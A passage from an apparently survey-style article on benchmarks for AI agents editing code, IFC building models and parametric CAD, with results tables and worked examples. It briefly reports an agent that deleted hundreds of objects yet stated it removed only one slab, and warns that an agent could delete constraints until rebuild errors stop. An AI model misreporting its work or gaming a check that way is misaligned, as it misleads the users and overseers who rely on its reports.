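A second experiment used 25 tasks, another small quantised model and a different agent program. With the map, the agent solved 8 issues instead of 6 and produced 17 patches instead of 10. It broke no tests with or without the map, so this experiment can't show whether the map prevents regressions. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they note that larger models may cope better with long instructions. There is suggestive evidence that a test map prevents the occasional disastrous patch, but little sign so far that it makes an ordinary patch safer.

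### Ranking the files that a change reaches

TDAD helps an agent find tests, but an agent also needs to find the other files it has to edit. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) measures how well search methods do this. In its *edit2ripple* task, the method receives one edited file, the changed lines and a description of the change's purpose. It then ranks every file in the codebase, and the correct answers are the other files that the developers changed for the same purpose.

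In one example from clap, a library for reading command-line options, the given edit lets the parser accept several default values instead of one. The developers also added 70 lines to the file that defines an option and 331 lines to a test file.

There are 58 such tasks, with 99 files to find in total. Each score below is the share of a task's correct files that appeared in the first 5 or 20 results, averaged across tasks.

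| Method | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (compares meaning) | 0.481 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (compares meaning) | 0.491 | 0.683 |
| RepoMap (uses names, references and code structure) | 0.364 | 0.616 |
| BM25 (matches words) | 0.207 | 0.499 |

Even the best method's first 20 results left out 29% of the files the developers had changed. Tasks had fewer than two such files on average, so usually at least 18 of the 20 results were files the developers hadn't changed, and an agent would have to read them to find that out.

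The method based on code structure did worse than two that compare meaning, perhaps partly because of how Qin and Xie chose the answers. Developers often change files together because they concern the same feature, and such files tend to resemble each other whether or not one calls the other. On another task in the benchmark, tracing a failed test to the faulty source file, RepoMap did best, with 0.837 in the first 20. Qin and Xie combined its rankings with those of Qwen3-Embedding-8B and got 0.880, so an agent probably needs both kinds of search.

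The task doesn't count a file as a correct answer if the developers inspected it and rightly left it unchanged, even though impact analysis should list that file. It also scores a single ranking and doesn't let an agent follow up on what it finds.

### Searching when an interface changes

A harness can search for what an edit may affect when the agent proposes it, instead of preparing a map in advance. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness around the coding agent Claude Code that does this and also keeps written notes on the project. Three kinds of edit trigger a search: changing how other code must call a function, replacing a whole file in a way that alters or removes definitions, and deleting a source file. The harness searches using the code's syntax where possible and matches text otherwise. It returns a limited list of source files, tests and documentation,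 and the agent decides which of them matter.

Zou and colleagues illustrate this with a function, `load_config(path)`, that gains a required argument for the text encoding. The search finds two callers, a service and a command-line program, along with a test and an example in the README file. The agent updates the service and makes a note to return to the command-line program. Later edits push that note out of the short summary the agent normally sees. When the agent keeps rereading the same file, the harness starts a separate session that reads the full log and recovers the note about the command-line program.

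An edit to the body of a function doesn't normally trigger a search for other code it affects. The web shop's change from euros to cents could therefore go unnoticed, because the invoice code still calls the function the same way.

Zou and colleagues compared the harness with plain Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. They tested them on RefactorBench, a set of code-restructuring tasks, which they arranged into chains. The share of follow-up checks passed rose from 87.0% with plain Claude Code to 95.4% with the harness. The pass rate rose from 82.7% to 94.4% for checks on imports and from 90.9% to 100% for checks on documentation. It stayed at 93.3% for checks on callers, even though the harness searches for callers. The share of chains completed in full rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, which would fit an increase from 5 to 6 out of 17.

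On ChainSWE, where the agent fixes a series of related bugs in one codebase, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but regressions also rose, from 16 to 23. The agent used more tokens and took about 28% longer on these tasks. Zou and colleagues tested the harness only as a whole, so the gains could come from the notes, the reminders or the search. The rise in regressions suggests that an agent that searches for related code still needs to run the tests.

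Any stored map of the code also goes out of date as the agent works. If an agent moves a function and then consults an index built before the move, it gets an outdated list of callers. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) addresses this problem for queries that combine the source code with stored data derived from it. It builds on methods that recompute only the affected part of an analysis after each change.

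### Dependencies that the file does not show

*Static analysis* reads code without running it, so it can miss dependencies that exist only while a program runs. Suppose a program joins `export_` to whatever file type the user picks and calls the function with that name. If an agent renames `export_csv`, a search for the old name won't find the call, because the calling code never contains the full name. Alonso and colleagues list three things that TDAD's analysis can't capture: code that a program generates as it runs, calls whose target depends on an object's type, and functions that a program replaces while running.

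Other dependencies run through data. In the price service described earlier, only the database connected the bulk update to the cache, so a graph of calls and imports could easily miss the link. Watching the program run can reveal such connections, but only on the paths that are executed. An analyst can also add an arrow to the graph for every connection that might exist. The graph is then less likely to miss a dependency, but it gives the agent more code to check, and the agent can end up rechecking most of the codebase after every edit.

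Building models have the same problem when an export leaves out relationships. For their editing tasks, Zhang and colleagues identify the elements that depend on an edited one only from relationships recorded in the file, such as space boundaries. Their task generator doesn't infer missing relationships from the geometry. The follow-up changes a task requires therefore depend on the export as well as on the building.

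Missing links can reverse the grading. If the records that link the partition to the two rooms are removed, the rooms are no longer listed as dependents, and the preservation condition protects them as unrelated objects. When the partition moves half a metre, an agent that leaves both room outlines half a metre out of place can pass, while an agent that moves them to meet the wall fails for changing something outside the allowed set. The checker applies its specification correctly, but the specification is wrong because the file it was based on lacks those records.

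Files without wall connections or space boundaries are common enough that Zhang and colleagues left both out of a fifth of their synthetic training buildings, to imitate sparse exports from Revit. An agent could infer the missing relationships by looking for room edges that lie along a wall face and for walls whose ends touch. Geometry doesn't always show what depends on what, since a cupboard standing against a wall may or may not belong there. The agent can still use a guessed dependency to decide what to recheck, because a wrong guess does little harm there. It should ask before using the guess to move the cupboard, which could damage a part that was correct.

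## Building models: whether the dependent parts follow

Once an agent has found the parts that depend on a wall, it still has to edit those that don't move with it. As with the partition moved earlier, openings and doors usually follow their wall, but the agent has to move room outlines, boundary surfaces and joined wall ends itself. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents 28 helper functions for inspecting and editing a model, but an editing helper changes only the object it is called on, so the agent still has to decide which rooms and wall ends to edit and in which direction to move them.

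Deleting an element can leave its dependent parts behind. If an agent deletes only a door, the door's opening remains as a hole in the wall. If it deletes a wall, the wall's openings can remain in the file with nothing to cut. When an agent adds a wall, it also has to write the records that connect the wall to its neighbours and to the rooms it bounds.

### Parts that share the same data

Walls can share single points as well as whole profiles. Suppose the outlines of two walls refer to the same point, at x = 4 m. An agent that changes the point to x = 4.5 m to lengthen one wall also moves a corner of the other. To avoid this, the agent can give the first wall its own copy of the point and edit the copy. Zhang and colleagues' helpers do this automatically. Walls can also share a set of properties, so an agent that marks one wall as fire-rated may mark several.

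Deleting shared data does more damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on a hotel model exported from Revit, an agent had to delete one footing slab and change nothing else. The deletion spread to geometry records that other objects were still using. The edit removed 273 objects, altered 406 more and dropped 4,638 relationships, some of them on other storeys. In its final message, the agent said it had removed only the slab. The checkers rejected the edit, but the agent didn't see their results while it worked.

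### BIM-Edit: matching one finished file

For BIM-Edit, Nithyanantham and colleagues wrote 324 tasks on 11 realistic buildings and 36 small scenes, split equally among creating, updating and deleting an object. Each edit comes in three wordings. A direct instruction gives the target's identifier, a spatial one describes its position, and a topological one describes its relationships, such as the rooms a wall separates. A person also made each edit by hand to produce a reference file, and the score depends on how closely the agent's changes match it.

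The final score is the average of three scores between 0 and 1. For geometry, the evaluator samples points on the surfaces of the edited objects in both files and calculates

geometry = exp(−5 × d / D)

where d is the median distance from a point in one file to the nearest point in the other, and D is the diagonal of a box around both sets of points. If d is a tenth of D, the score is 0.61. The semantic score gives half its weight to the object's type and half to its properties. The topology score compares the lists of changes:

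topology = 0.3 × F(objects) + 0.7 × F(relationships)

Here F is the F1 score, which is high only if the agent made most of the reference changes and few others.

Nithyanantham and colleagues tested seven models. They counted a task as solved if all three scores reached 98%.

| Model | Average score | Geometry | Semantics | Topology | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49.5 | 68.9 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 1.5% |
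| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.6 | 59.2 | 35.9 | 47.8 | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 46.2 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 50.1 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 43.9 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 39.8 | 45.2 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.5 | 44.9 | 29.9 | 37.8 | 0.9% |

The best solve rate was 3.4%, or 11 of 324 tasks. Most models did about as well on the realistic buildings, which average 615 objects, as on the small scenes, which average 21. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up its 20 tool calls on 46% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 Pro almost never ran out but scored slightly lower, so running out of tool calls doesn't explain the poor results across models.

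In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to lengthen a wall to 10.852 m. It updated the wall's outline and centre line correctly and got full marks for geometry and semantics. But it didn't revisit the wall's connections to its neighbours, so it scored only 0.47 for topology.

A broken design can also get a high topology score. GPT-5.4 Pro had to make a wall 0.24 m thick, but it changed the wrong side of the outline, cutting it from 4.45 m to 0.24 m and leaving a stub. The edit still scored 1.0 for topology, presumably because neither it nor the correct edit changed any relationship records. The file still listed the stub as a boundary of two rooms. The edit scored 0.38 for geometry and 0.72 for semantics, so it averaged 0.70, well above the best model's average.

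In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to move a window 1 m in the y direction. It changed the y coordinate of the window's opening from 0.1 to 1.1, confirmed that the window was still attached to the opening, and reported success. It scored zero on all three measures because the window's position didn't match the reference file. The opening's original coordinates, (11.3, 0.1, 0.9), look like distances along the wall, through it and up it. If they are, the agent moved the window 1 m out of the wall, but the user wanted it moved along the wall.

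### BIBIMBAP: adding and deleting

*BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, replaced the reference file with a test script for each task. The script checks a few criteria, such as whether a new door exists, has the right size and position, and fills an opening in the wall. A task's score is the share of its criteria that the agent meets. One criterion, integrity, covers the rest of the model. It requires the edit to create no clashes, leave other elements unchanged and keep the necessary relationships intact.

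Of the 100 tasks, 55 are questions about a building. The other 45 are split equally between creating, updating and deleting something. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best published overall score, 50.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 31.3% and Gemini 3 Flash with 30.8%. Claude scored 81.1% on creation and 18.9% on deletion. Integrity was the hardest criterion for every model.

Kujat and colleagues attribute many of the deletion failures to what the agent leaves behind, such as the opening of a deleted door. That can't fully explain Claude's score. Each deletion task has two criteria, that the target is gone and that integrity holds, so an agent that removed every target but always broke integrity would still score 50%. If the scripts follow the published rule, Claude failed to remove the right object in most of the deletion tasks. GPT-5 Mini scored half as much as Claude overall but did best on deletion,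 with 43.3%. There were only 15 deletion tasks, though, so one task is worth almost 7 points.

The buildings are small and contain little beyond what each task needs. The scripts also don't check whether an updated object keeps its other properties, so an agent can delete a wall, draw a new one in the right place and pass, even if the new wall lacks the original's fire rating.

### IfcEditBench: how far a change has to reach

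IfcEditBench, Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, has 1,990 tasks on 13 building projects that they kept out of training. The projects include a dental clinic with 1,080 walls, and four are student exercises. The agent is graded on strict success, with no partial credit. They sort the tasks into four tiers by what else has to change along with the target.

| Tier | Typical task | What has to follow | Tasks |
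|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer a question, or change a property of one element | Nothing | 281 |
| 1 | Move a wall with its openings, delete a door, create a slab | Openings, doors and windows; a deleted door's opening goes too | 1,509 |
| 2 | Move a wall that bounds rooms | Also the room faces and boundary surfaces at the wall | 100 |
| 3 | Move a wall joined to other walls | Also the joined wall ends | 100 |

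In one tier 2 task, the agent has to move a wall in the dental clinic by 0.75 m. The wall has one opening and bounds one listed room, so the agent must also make sure the opening follows, reshape the room and shift its boundary surface. Two other walls meet the moved wall, but at tier 2 the agent can leave them detached and still pass.

Zhang and colleagues ran five general-purpose models that had no training on these tasks. All had the helper functions and 20 rounds of tool calls.

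| Model | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92.5% | 89.3% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.4% | 68.2% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.8% | 62.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.5% | 60.6% | 25.0% | 27.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 13.0% | 16.1% |

Models succeed much less often when moving a wall also requires updating the room boundaries. Gemma, DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model solved 76.5 to 85.8% of the tasks that involve a single element, but 13.0 to 38.0% of the wall moves that require room boundaries to change too. The success rate of Kimi K3, the strongest of the five models, fell from 92.5% to 74.0%.

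The contrast is sharper still for edits alone. Tier 0 consists of the benchmark's 200 questions and 81 edits. With the question results subtracted, Gemma, DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model passed between 84 and 95% of the edits, and Kimi K3 passed all 81.

The agents failed even though their instructions specified what had to follow. The dental clinic task requires the rooms bounded by the wall, and their space boundaries, to follow the new wall face. A user who just asks for the wall to move gives the agent less help, so these figures may overstate how well agents handle ordinary requests.

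The gap between tiers doesn't come only from dependencies. Moving a wall also involves geometry, which changing a property doesn't, so a fairer comparison would grade the same wall moves at every tier. Zhang and colleagues generated some moves at several tiers but didn't publish separate results for them. The number of steps also matters, because a wall move with two rooms and two boundary surfaces gives an agent several chances to go wrong, even if each step is easy. If Gemma succeeded on each of two unrelated edits 68% of the time, its overall rate, it would get both right 46% of the time. It succeeded on 42% of instructions that combined several changes.

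Four of the five models did better at tier 3 than at tier 2, although tier 3 is meant to be harder. The reason may be what the files record. A house in Munich supplied 37 of the 100 tier 3 tasks, and its file lists wall connections but no space boundaries. Agents working on it had to keep the walls joined but didn't have to update any rooms. Six of the 13 projects record neither kind of relationship, so they have no tasks in the upper two tiers.

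### Most failures begin at the target

Across the whole benchmark, more edits failed on intent than on dependency. The table gives the share of all 1,990 tasks in each category. The fifth column gives the share of tasks where the agent did what the user asked but the edit still failed, calculated as the intent rate minus strict success.

| Model | Intent met | Dependency met | Preservation met | Intent met, edit failed | No edit made |
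|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 80.4% | 96.4% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.6% | 80.9% | 95.7% | 6.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.5% | 56.7% | 97.7% | 3.4% | 70.3% |

When DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model missed the intent, it was mostly because they never changed the file. Each ran out of tool calls on about a fifth of the tasks. Gemma nearly always changed something, but often the wrong thing. It did especially badly when the instruction used a route through the building to identify an element, such as the wall on the left after entering through a certain door. It passed 44% of those tasks.

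The smallest model has the best preservation score because it left the file untouched in 70% of tasks, and so damaged nothing in them. A high preservation rate is informative only alongside the intent rate.

In 3.4 to 9.5% of all tasks, the agent's edit was locally correct but failed. Among tasks where the agent met the intent, this happened in about one in eight for Gemma and one in 24 for Kimi K3. An architect who checked only the requested change would have accepted all of these edits.

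These overall figures probably understate the problem for someone who moves a lot of walls. Only a tenth of the benchmark's tasks move a wall that has rooms or joined walls to update. Many of the other tasks have few dependents, and a task with none passes the dependency check automatically. In a real building, nearly every interior wall bounds a room and meets another wall. Zhang and colleagues don't break the checker results down by tier, so it isn't clear how many of the failed wall moves shifted the wall without updating a room and how many never moved the wall.

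### Why the benchmarks disagree

Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.6 out of 100 on the creation tasks in BIM-Edit and passed 60.8% of those in IfcEditBench. Much of the difference comes from how the two benchmarks define a correct result. In one IfcEditBench task, the model has to add a door of a given size anywhere along a wall, and any position that fits will pass. BIM-Edit compares the new object with the one a person drew, including its position, properties and relationships. Nithyanantham and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference file can penalise a valid alternative when the instruction is ambiguous.

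Comparing an edit with a reference file can also give too much credit. On update tasks, BIM-Edit compares the target object's final state in the edited file with its state in the reference file, and an unedited object may already be close to the reference. On one wall update, GPT-5.4 Pro left the building unchanged and scored 0.81. Such partial credit helps explain how a model can average nearly 50 while solving almost no tasks.

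An agent's success also depends on its tools. In BIM-Edit, the agents wrote their own code with IfcOpenShell, a general library for reading and editing IFC files. IfcEditBench agents could also call helpers that copy shared data before changing it and clean up the relationships of a deleted object. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a different published set of tools, MCP4IFC, its success rate on IfcEditBench fell from 61.1% to 39.4%, and from 13% to 2% at tier 2. Part of the drop came from long tool outputs that overflowed the model's context.

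But the tools can't account for the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues also ran three of the models on all the benchmarks with the same tools.

| Model | IfcEditBench, tasks passed | BIM-Edit, average score | BIBIMBAP, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.1% | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4% | 35.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1% | 21.5 | 30.3 |

The two stronger models had their highest scores on IfcEditBench, while the weakest had its lowest score there, where it got no credit for half-finished work. The BIM-Edit column is approximate because the official scoring program isn't public. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the program and tuned it to match released results. On two runs they hadn't used for tuning, their version's average was within about 2 points of the official one, but its score for a typical task was off by 20 points.

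The mix of tasks also differs. A third of BIM-Edit's tasks create something, compared with 18% in IfcEditBench. In the four BIM-Edit runs with published files, creation averaged 26 points, deletion 51 and updates 57. In BIBIMBAP, creation was Claude's best category, and Kujat and colleagues explain that most of their creation tasks involve simple elements with explicit dimensions. So results differ across the benchmarks on whether adding or deleting is harder for an agent. Kimi K3 passed 88.5% of the deletion tasks in IfcEditBench and scored 36.7% on those in BIBIMBAP, with the same helpers both times.

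IfcEditBench gives the most direct answer on whether dependent parts follow an edit, because it tests those parts separately. A building-model practitioner reviewed 30 edits by one of Zhang and colleagues' trained agents. The practitioner could judge only 21 of them from the before-and-after views, and agreed with the benchmark's checkers on 19 of those 21. The other nine mostly depended on something the views didn't show, such as a slab's thickness or the width of an opening, so viewing an edited building is a poor substitute for measuring it.

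One of the two disagreements came from the house in Munich. The agent moved a wall and adjusted a basement room that touched it. The practitioner accepted the edit, but the checkers rejected it because no record linked the room to the wall, which is the reversed grading described earlier.

### Agents that resolve clashes

In the benchmarks, a user asks for a particular change, but on a building project many edits start from a clash, where two parts occupy the same space or one blocks the use of the other. Architects, structural engineers and services engineers usually build separate models, and coordinators combine them and run a program that lists the clashes. Harode, Thabet and Gao (2026) write in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning to Automate Mechanical and Plumbing Trade Clash Resolution* that resolving clashes is still slow, manual work, partly because coordinators have to avoid creating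 new ones.

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated BIM Conflict Resolution Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by trial and error on a building model of one family house. The agent isn't a language model. It has eight actions: it can move an element 10 mm either way along each of three axes, or turn it 90 degrees in either direction. After each action, the commercial program Solibri rechecks the building model. The agent gains or loses 1 point when the number of target conflicts changes, 1 point when the number of new conflicts changes, and 0.2 points when their severity changes.

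The penalty for new conflicts discourages the endless repair seen with the three pipes. The agent learned to resolve the conflicts in its test cases, which included air vents in the way of doors and columns too close to windows. But it didn't have to adjust the dependent parts itself. Jiang and colleagues programmed the training environment to change the length of the connected ducts and move their fittings whenever the agent moves an air vent. Their results show that an agent can learn where to move a part, but not whether it could also learn which other parts must move as a result.

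Harode and colleagues tried a similar approach on clashes between ducts and pipes. They trained for only 1,000 episodes to see whether the method was feasible, and performance improved unevenly without levelling off. They also describe earlier work by Hu and colleagues, who improved predictions of how clashing elements should move by including the dependencies between them. That system couldn't resolve clashes where both elements had to move, because its training data had no such examples.

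All of this relies on a program that finds the clashes, and such programs can fail silently. Kuklev's *A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes a system, with clash detection, for building models that agents write. During testing, its geometry software reported that some twisted shapes had no overlapping volume and that the calculation had succeeded. The answer was wrong for shapes twisted by nine degrees or more, including the towers in the project's own demonstrations. The system now gives no result in such cases. Similarly, if a door's host wall is missing from the file, the system keeps the link and marks it as unresolved, so a later check can tell a missing record from a part with no dependents.

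### Newer models and real projects

Kimi K3 is the most recent general-purpose model with public scores on these benchmarks. It scored 62.9% on BIBIMBAP, compared with 50.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but it had the helpers and Claude didn't. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, also beat Claude's score when it had the helpers, so part of Kimi K3's lead probably comes from the tools. The closed models in the published tables, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all have successors without public scores. Models trained on IFC editing do much better on wall moves than the general ones in the tier table. The low scores therefore come from models from the first half of 2026 working with basic tools, and they are weak evidence about what the best agents can do now.

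There is no public record of an agent's edit causing a failure on a commercial building project. The closest case is the hotel slab, which came from a benchmark run on a student exercise. The lack of reports is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. In *Agentic BIM's missing infrastructure*, an article in the trade publication *AEC Magazine*, Day writes that the building industry has no disclosure requirement or testing protocol for errors made by AI agents. Day adds that when an agent routes pipes and ducts through a ceiling, current software can report whether they clash, but not whether the agent applied the building code correctly. A firm could find such an error during construction and fix it on site without tracing it to the agent's edit.

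## Parametric CAD: when the software carries the change through

Unlike an IFC file, a parametric CAD model updates the parts of a design that depend on a changed value, as long as someone has recorded those relationships. The agent therefore has to change the right value and record relationships that will still hold after the next change.

### One rebuild, step by step

The *feature history* of a CAD model is the ordered list of operations that build the part. Most operations start from a sketch, a flat drawing made of lines, arcs and circles. The stored coordinates give the sketch only its starting shape, while *constraints* are the conditions it must keep meeting as it changes. A geometric constraint might keep two lines perpendicular, and a dimensional one might set a line's length to 20 mm. Two lines that are both 20 mm long can have different lengths after an edit unless a constraint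 keeps them equal. When the program replays the history, a solver adjusts each sketch until every constraint holds.

Suppose the 100 mm plate from the earlier example is 60 mm deep and 10 mm thick, with an 8 mm hole in the middle and one rounded edge. As before, a user widens it to 120 mm.

| Step | Recorded instruction | Width 100 mm | Width 120 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sketch | Rectangle with its left side fixed | Right side at 100 | Right side at 120 |
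| 2. Extrude | Raise the rectangle by 10 mm | Block 100 × 60 × 10 | Block 120 × 60 × 10 |
| 3. Sketch on the top face | Circle 8 mm across, centred on the face | Centre at 50 | Centre at 60 |
| 4. Cut | Remove the circle to a depth of 10 mm | Hole goes through | Hole goes through |
| 5. Round | Round the edge at the point (100, 30, 10) | Top right edge is rounded | No edge at that point, so the step fails |

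The last step fails because it identifies the edge by a fixed location. After the edit, the stored point lies on the flat top face, 20 mm from the edge it used to mark. *HistCAD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also stores edges by fixed location in a large collection of feature histories.

That failure at least produces an error, whereas a missing constraint in step 3 would leave the hole off centre without producing any error. If the user had made the plate 15 mm thick instead, step 4 would still have cut 10 mm deep, leaving 5 mm of material at the bottom of the hole. A parameter can also control the wrong feature. If an agent defines the hole's diameter as 8% of the plate's width, the hole is the correct 8 mm when the plate is 100 mm wide but grows to 9.6 mm when the plate is widened to 120 mm.

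Storing a face or edge by number is risky because an edit can change the numbering. A later operation may then fail or apply to a different face or edge. Sun and Sha (2026) call this the *topological naming problem* in *LLM4CAD-Editor*. An edit can also remove geometry that a later step needs. If someone deletes the plate's hole, a later step that bevels the hole's rim has no edge to bevel.

### CADEngBench: editing parts and building editable ones

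*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on 300 parts, with two tasks for each part. In one, the model wrote a program to build the part from a description and pictures. In the other, it received an existing part and made one requested change. Of the parts, 159 came from *BenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark of CAD programs, and 141 came from a public set of feature histories made in Autodesk's Fusion 360.

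| Check | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Valid solid | The program runs and produces a valid solid, which another program can load from an exported file |
| Requirements | Dimensions and holes match the description, walls are at least 1 mm thick, and holes are at least 2 mm across and at most eight times as deep as they are wide |
| Parameter change | At several values of one named parameter, the part rebuilds, the intended feature changes and protected features stay the same |
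| Edit | The edited part rebuilds, a hidden measurement confirms the change, and listed properties stay the same |
| Physics | Under the same load, stress and deformation stay close to those of a reference part |

The edit check covers validity, intent and preservation, but it has no separate list of dependents that must also change. The physics check applies to 164 of the parts.

| Model | Valid solid | Requirements | Parameter change | Edit |
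|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 70.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 29.3% | 8.3% | 16.5% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.3% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 28.3% | 41.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.3% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 12.7% | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 47.3% | 13.3% | 30.7% | 59.3% |

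Models passed 59 to 72% of the edits, but only 6 to 41% of the programs they wrote from scratch produced a part that kept its behaviour when a parameter changed. Much of that gap comes from programs that never produced a valid solid. Across the eight models, 1,030 of 2,400 programs did, and about 68% of those (699) passed the parameter test.

In the other cases, the part may look fine until someone tries to change it. Gemini 3 Flash built a part that met every requirement and had a parameter for the size of its chamfer, a bevelled edge. When Singh and colleagues rebuilt the part with six different values for that parameter, all six versions had the same shape and volume, because the parameter controlled nothing.

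A mistake in a flange, a disc-shaped rim with a ring of bolt holes, was harder to spot. The generated program wrongly made the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes change size with the parameter for the flange's radius. Testing a single radius could miss the mistake, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part. Both are far below the benchmark's limit of 125 MPa, so the flange was in no danger of breaking under that load. The bolt holes matter more in practice, because they move whenever the radius changes and would no longer line up with the holes in the part the flange bolts to.

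Testing a single value can hide an error. In the physics test, which varied one parameter per part, 22 of 435 cases (about 5%) got a different verdict once the parameter moved away from its default.

Every edit to the Fusion 360 histories set a new value for an extrusion distance or a sketch radius. Models passed 247 of 248 edits when the history added a single separate body, but only 40 to 46% when it involved joins, cuts or several bodies. Parts with more complicated histories may also be harder in other ways, but the size of the drop suggests that models struggle when other geometry is attached to what they change.

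### Joints between parts

In the earlier example, a bolt on a bracket had to stay aligned with a hole in the plate. An assembly model can record such a dependency as a *joint*, which specifies the faces or edges that meet and the movement allowed between them. An agent that gets the joint wrong misunderstands how a change to either part should affect the other.

Singh and colleagues gave the models 120 pairs of separate bodies, with every face and edge labelled. The bodies in the full dataset have about 58 faces and edges each, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named the right pair of faces or edges in its first answer for 62.5% of the body pairs. For only 23.3% did it also give the right type of joint, with the bodies in the right roles. When it also had to position the joint correctly, so that a simulation could run the movement, its score fell to 15.8%.

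No model solved any of the six pin-slot joints, where a pin turns and also slides along a slot. Some other answers may have been marked wrong unfairly, because two bodies can often be fixed together at any of several flat faces and the dataset lists only joints that a designer used.

### Newer models

The eight models in CADEngBench date from 2025 and early 2026. They had one attempt per task, with little or no reasoning, so they could not rebuild a part and inspect it.

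In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra far more freedom. It could run code, check its work and revise it, and it spent up to 112 minutes on a part. It had to turn 11 finished shapes with no feature history into editable SOLIDWORKS models. Five of the 11 results, including all three complex parts, contained invalid solids. The researchers then changed ten dimensions in each of the other six, one at a time, and required the dependent geometry to update to match.

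Of those 60 changes, 52 passed. Only 4 of the 11 models were valid and passed all ten changes. In one failure, a housing became deeper but its holes didn't update, so the added material closed their openings, as in the earlier example of the thicker plate. The 87% pass rate covers only the six easiest parts, the ones that passed the validity check, so it looks better next to the CADEngBench figures than it should.

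*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) compared 13 combinations of model and agent program in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. In 30 of the tasks, the agent built a part from a description and then an edited version of it. The score combines how closely each shape matches a reference with how many of the specified dimensions are correct, and a zero for either version makes the whole task zero. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex had the best average score, 44.4%, and every system scored zero on five of the tasks. The results show that current agents still have trouble producing two correct related parts. They don't measure how well agents edit a file someone else made, and an agent can build the second version from scratch.

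### Do the constraints survive an edit?

Dong and colleagues test the constraints themselves. HistCAD contains 180,495 feature histories. For the test, they remove every sketch constraint but keep the shapes and operations. A language model then writes new constraints for all the sketches without being given the edit that will follow. A program then changes one dimension and rebuilds the part.

To pass, the CAD model with the new constraints must first reproduce the original shape. After the edit, the changed dimension must have its new value, the chosen relationships and other dimensions in that sketch must be intact, and the whole history must rebuild. Dong and colleagues ran 500 edits on parts from an academic collection that uses only extrusions, and 500 on industrial parts with longer and more varied histories. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to write the constraints.

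| Stage reached | Academic | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Original shape reproduced | 61.8% | 51.8% |
| New dimension reached and part rebuilt | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| Relationships and other dimensions also intact | 52.4% | 29.0% |

These are the best results, and they probably overstate the model's ability. The model also received a written description of how each part was built. These descriptions were generated before the constraints were removed, so they could mention the missing relationships. Without the descriptions, 40.4% of the academic edits and 22.2% of the industrial ones passed.

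In a second experiment, which used no AI predictions, Dong and colleagues removed every constraint from the sketch being edited except those that join the ends of lines and arcs. They left the other sketches unchanged. The success rate fell from 99.6% with all the original constraints to 53.0% on the academic parts, and from 79.2% to 36.6% on the industrial parts.

Yet the stripped-down sketches reached the new dimension and rebuilt slightly more often than the originals, in 100% of academic cases against 99.6%, and 82.4% of industrial cases against 79.2%, because they had fewer constraints to conflict with the edit. An agent that treats a successful rebuild as proof of a correct edit could therefore make a model worse by deleting constraints until the errors stop. Even with the designers' own constraints in place, about a fifth of the industrial edits failed because some later operation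 no longer worked.

Constraints can be nearly right and still let features move out of place when a part is edited. In one academic example, the predicted constraints scored 0.955 out of 1 for agreement with the originals. After a change of diameter, the part rebuilt at the requested size, and 21 other relationships and dimensions held. But the centres of a circle and an arc, which were supposed to coincide, were 0.289 mm apart, exceeding the 0.01 mm tolerance.

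### When the request is vague

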